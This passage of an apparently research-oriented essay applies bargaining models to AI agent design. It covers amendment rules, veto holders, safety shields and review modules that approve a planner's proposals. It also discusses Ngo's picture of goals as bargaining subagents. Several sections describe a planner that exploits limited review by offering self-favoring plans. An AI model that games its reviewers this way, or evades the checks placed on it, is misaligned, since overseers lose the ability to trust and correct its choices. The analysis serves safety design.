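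Delay can cancel the benefit of an open rule. If members value an agreement in the next round half as much as one now, a 51-member group under an open rule loses two-thirds of the value on average. Even the members who don't propose can then expect slightly less than under a closed rule, 0.47 percent of the original sum instead of 0.49 percent. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small representative committee amend freely, then putting its result to a yes-or-no vote of the whole group.

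In Frechette and colleagues' experiment, the open rule had effects in the predicted direction, but they were smaller than predicted. Proposers kept $6.21 on average in accepted proposals, about $2 less than under the closed rule. About a quarter of first-round proposals failed, compared with 4 percent under the closed rule.

These results are for majority votes, where a proposer can ignore nearly half the members. In an agent with vetoes, the planner already has to satisfy every module, and amendments add a way to propose something better. The main obstacle is that a module that only scores plans can't write an amendment. Letting it adjust a few numbers, such as speed or the amount of water, would be easier, but it would miss improvements that require a different kind of plan.

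### Letting members write the list first

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, some designs include a safety shield. One kind of shield works out which actions are safe in the current situation, and the learner chooses among them. Another kind checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Only the first kind sets the agenda before the learner acts.

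Writing the list before the planner chooses lets members commit, which they can't do in the basic setter model. If the member at 4 can leave everything above 4 off the list, the planner's best choice is 4, which it prefers to the default. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* reverses these roles, with the proposer writing the menu and the veto holder picking from it.

A list containing everything the members would accept gives them no such advantage, because the planner would still pick 8 from it. A shield that removes only dangerous actions is a list of this kind, so it prevents harm but leaves the choice among safe actions to the planner. To share in the gains, the members would also have to remove safe options that are worse for them than others.

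That can cause deadlock. If each member can remove any option, the member at 4 may remove everything except 4 while the member at 6 removes everything except 6. The list is then empty, and both get the default. Letting each member set only an upper limit avoids this but gives all the power to the strictest member.

Lists also go out of date. If a kitchen fire moves all three ideal points to 10, a limit of 4 still keeps the robot at 4. Updating the list for each situation lets the robot adapt, but the members must then predict consequences as well as the planner does. A list applied to one action at a time can also allow a harmful plan whose steps each look safe.

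### Narrower repairs

Each of the following remedies targets one assumption behind the proposer's advantage.

Voting on each item separately stops the planner from using packages, but it also blocks packages that would help everyone. It makes no difference when there is only one issue, so the outcome in the example is still 8. A planner can also get around it by withholding the item a member wants until the other item has passed, so it works best with a rule that requires the planner to submit certain items.

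A safer default reduces the harm from refusing a proposal, and a default of 4 would give the strictest member its ideal point. But it would also block later changes that the other member and the planner prefer. Designers would need a good default for every situation, and if they could specify those defaults, they would have little need for a planner.

Independent information helps a member that can't judge what it is voting on. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali and colleagues give an example with eight plans. Each is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the member, and x averages 1, so a randomly chosen plan benefits both on average. The member can evaluate the proposal only a quarter of the time. The proposer offers a plan that benefits both in 84 percent of cases, but a member that can't check the plan accepts it only 17 percent of the time, because it may not benefit the member. About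 a third of proposals pass.

Giving an approver a better chance of evaluating proposals helps both it and the proposer up to a point, because the approver trusts more proposals. Beyond that point, the approver already accepts everything it can't check, so more information only makes it harder for the proposer to get a bad plan approved, and the proposer puts less effort into finding plans. This suggests strengthening the review module until approvers trust the proposer, though a cautious designer might go further, since catching bad plans may matter more than the proposer's effort.

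Limiting the proposer's search gives it less opportunity to pick a plan that favors itself. In the same example, the proposer's average payoff is 0.58 and the member's is 0.10. Drawing one of the eight plans at random and putting it to a vote would raise the averages to 0.90 and 1.03. A faster search can hurt both sides. In a version where the proposer looks for plans over time, doubling its search speed cuts its payoff by 44 percent and the member's by 35 percent, because the proposer holds out for plans that suit itself and the member trusts it less.

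Random selection works in this example only because a typical plan is good for both sides. A random sequence of robot movements would usually be useless or dangerous, so a real planner has to search. A designer could limit how many finished plans the planner compares, but a tight limit would also make it miss good ones.

Requiring the proposer to offer several options is a compromise that can backfire. A member that can never evaluate plans accepts a single proposal only when there are three or fewer possible plans. If the proposer must offer two, the member accepts one with up to six possible plans. But when the member can judge plans a quarter of the time and there are eight or more, two-option menus pass less often than single proposals. The proposer can offer one plan good enough for an informed member alongside its own favorite, and an uninformed member, which would have to pick blindly,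 then refuses both. When there are very many possible plans, the menu in this example must contain more than 37 percent of them before an uninformed member will choose from it.

### Agents as coalitions

Ngo's essay describes an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and bargain with each other. Some understand their situation well enough to protect themselves. An agent also has a general drive to make its goals simpler and more consistent, and bargaining between that drive and the individual goals shapes how the goals change. A less capable subagent can keep its influence as others grow smarter if it secured that influence early.

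The essay doesn't specify who proposes. It treats influence mainly as bargaining strength, which could come from a vote, an early agreement or something outside the procedure. For example, a subagent that sides with humans might gain influence because it could warn them about the other subagents, even if it never does. In the setter model, such a subagent can make refusal worse for the planner, and so might be able to demand more than an ordinary veto holder could.

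Ngo raises the problem that letting many subagents weigh in on every decision could cause the kind of decay Robin Hanson has described in organizations whose parts stop being separate. One solution Ngo considers is to draw clear boundaries between the subagents' responsibilities. A designer could extend this to proposals by letting the safety module propose limits on the robot arm's speed and the cost module propose changes to the cleaning schedule. A planner that favors the current speed could then no longer prevent a change from being proposed, but it could still veto one. The modules would also have to agree on which of them is responsible for decisions that cross the boundaries.

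Another option is to reorganize the subagents from time to time. Ngo notes that subagents may not trust a reorganization imposed from above, since whoever designs it could favor some interests over others. They could distrust whoever assigns the right to propose for the same reason. Ngo also asks why subagents would keep their agreements with no outside enforcer. He suggests that an agent might keep its earlier commitments because it wants its future self to keep its current ones, but he calls the whole approach speculative.
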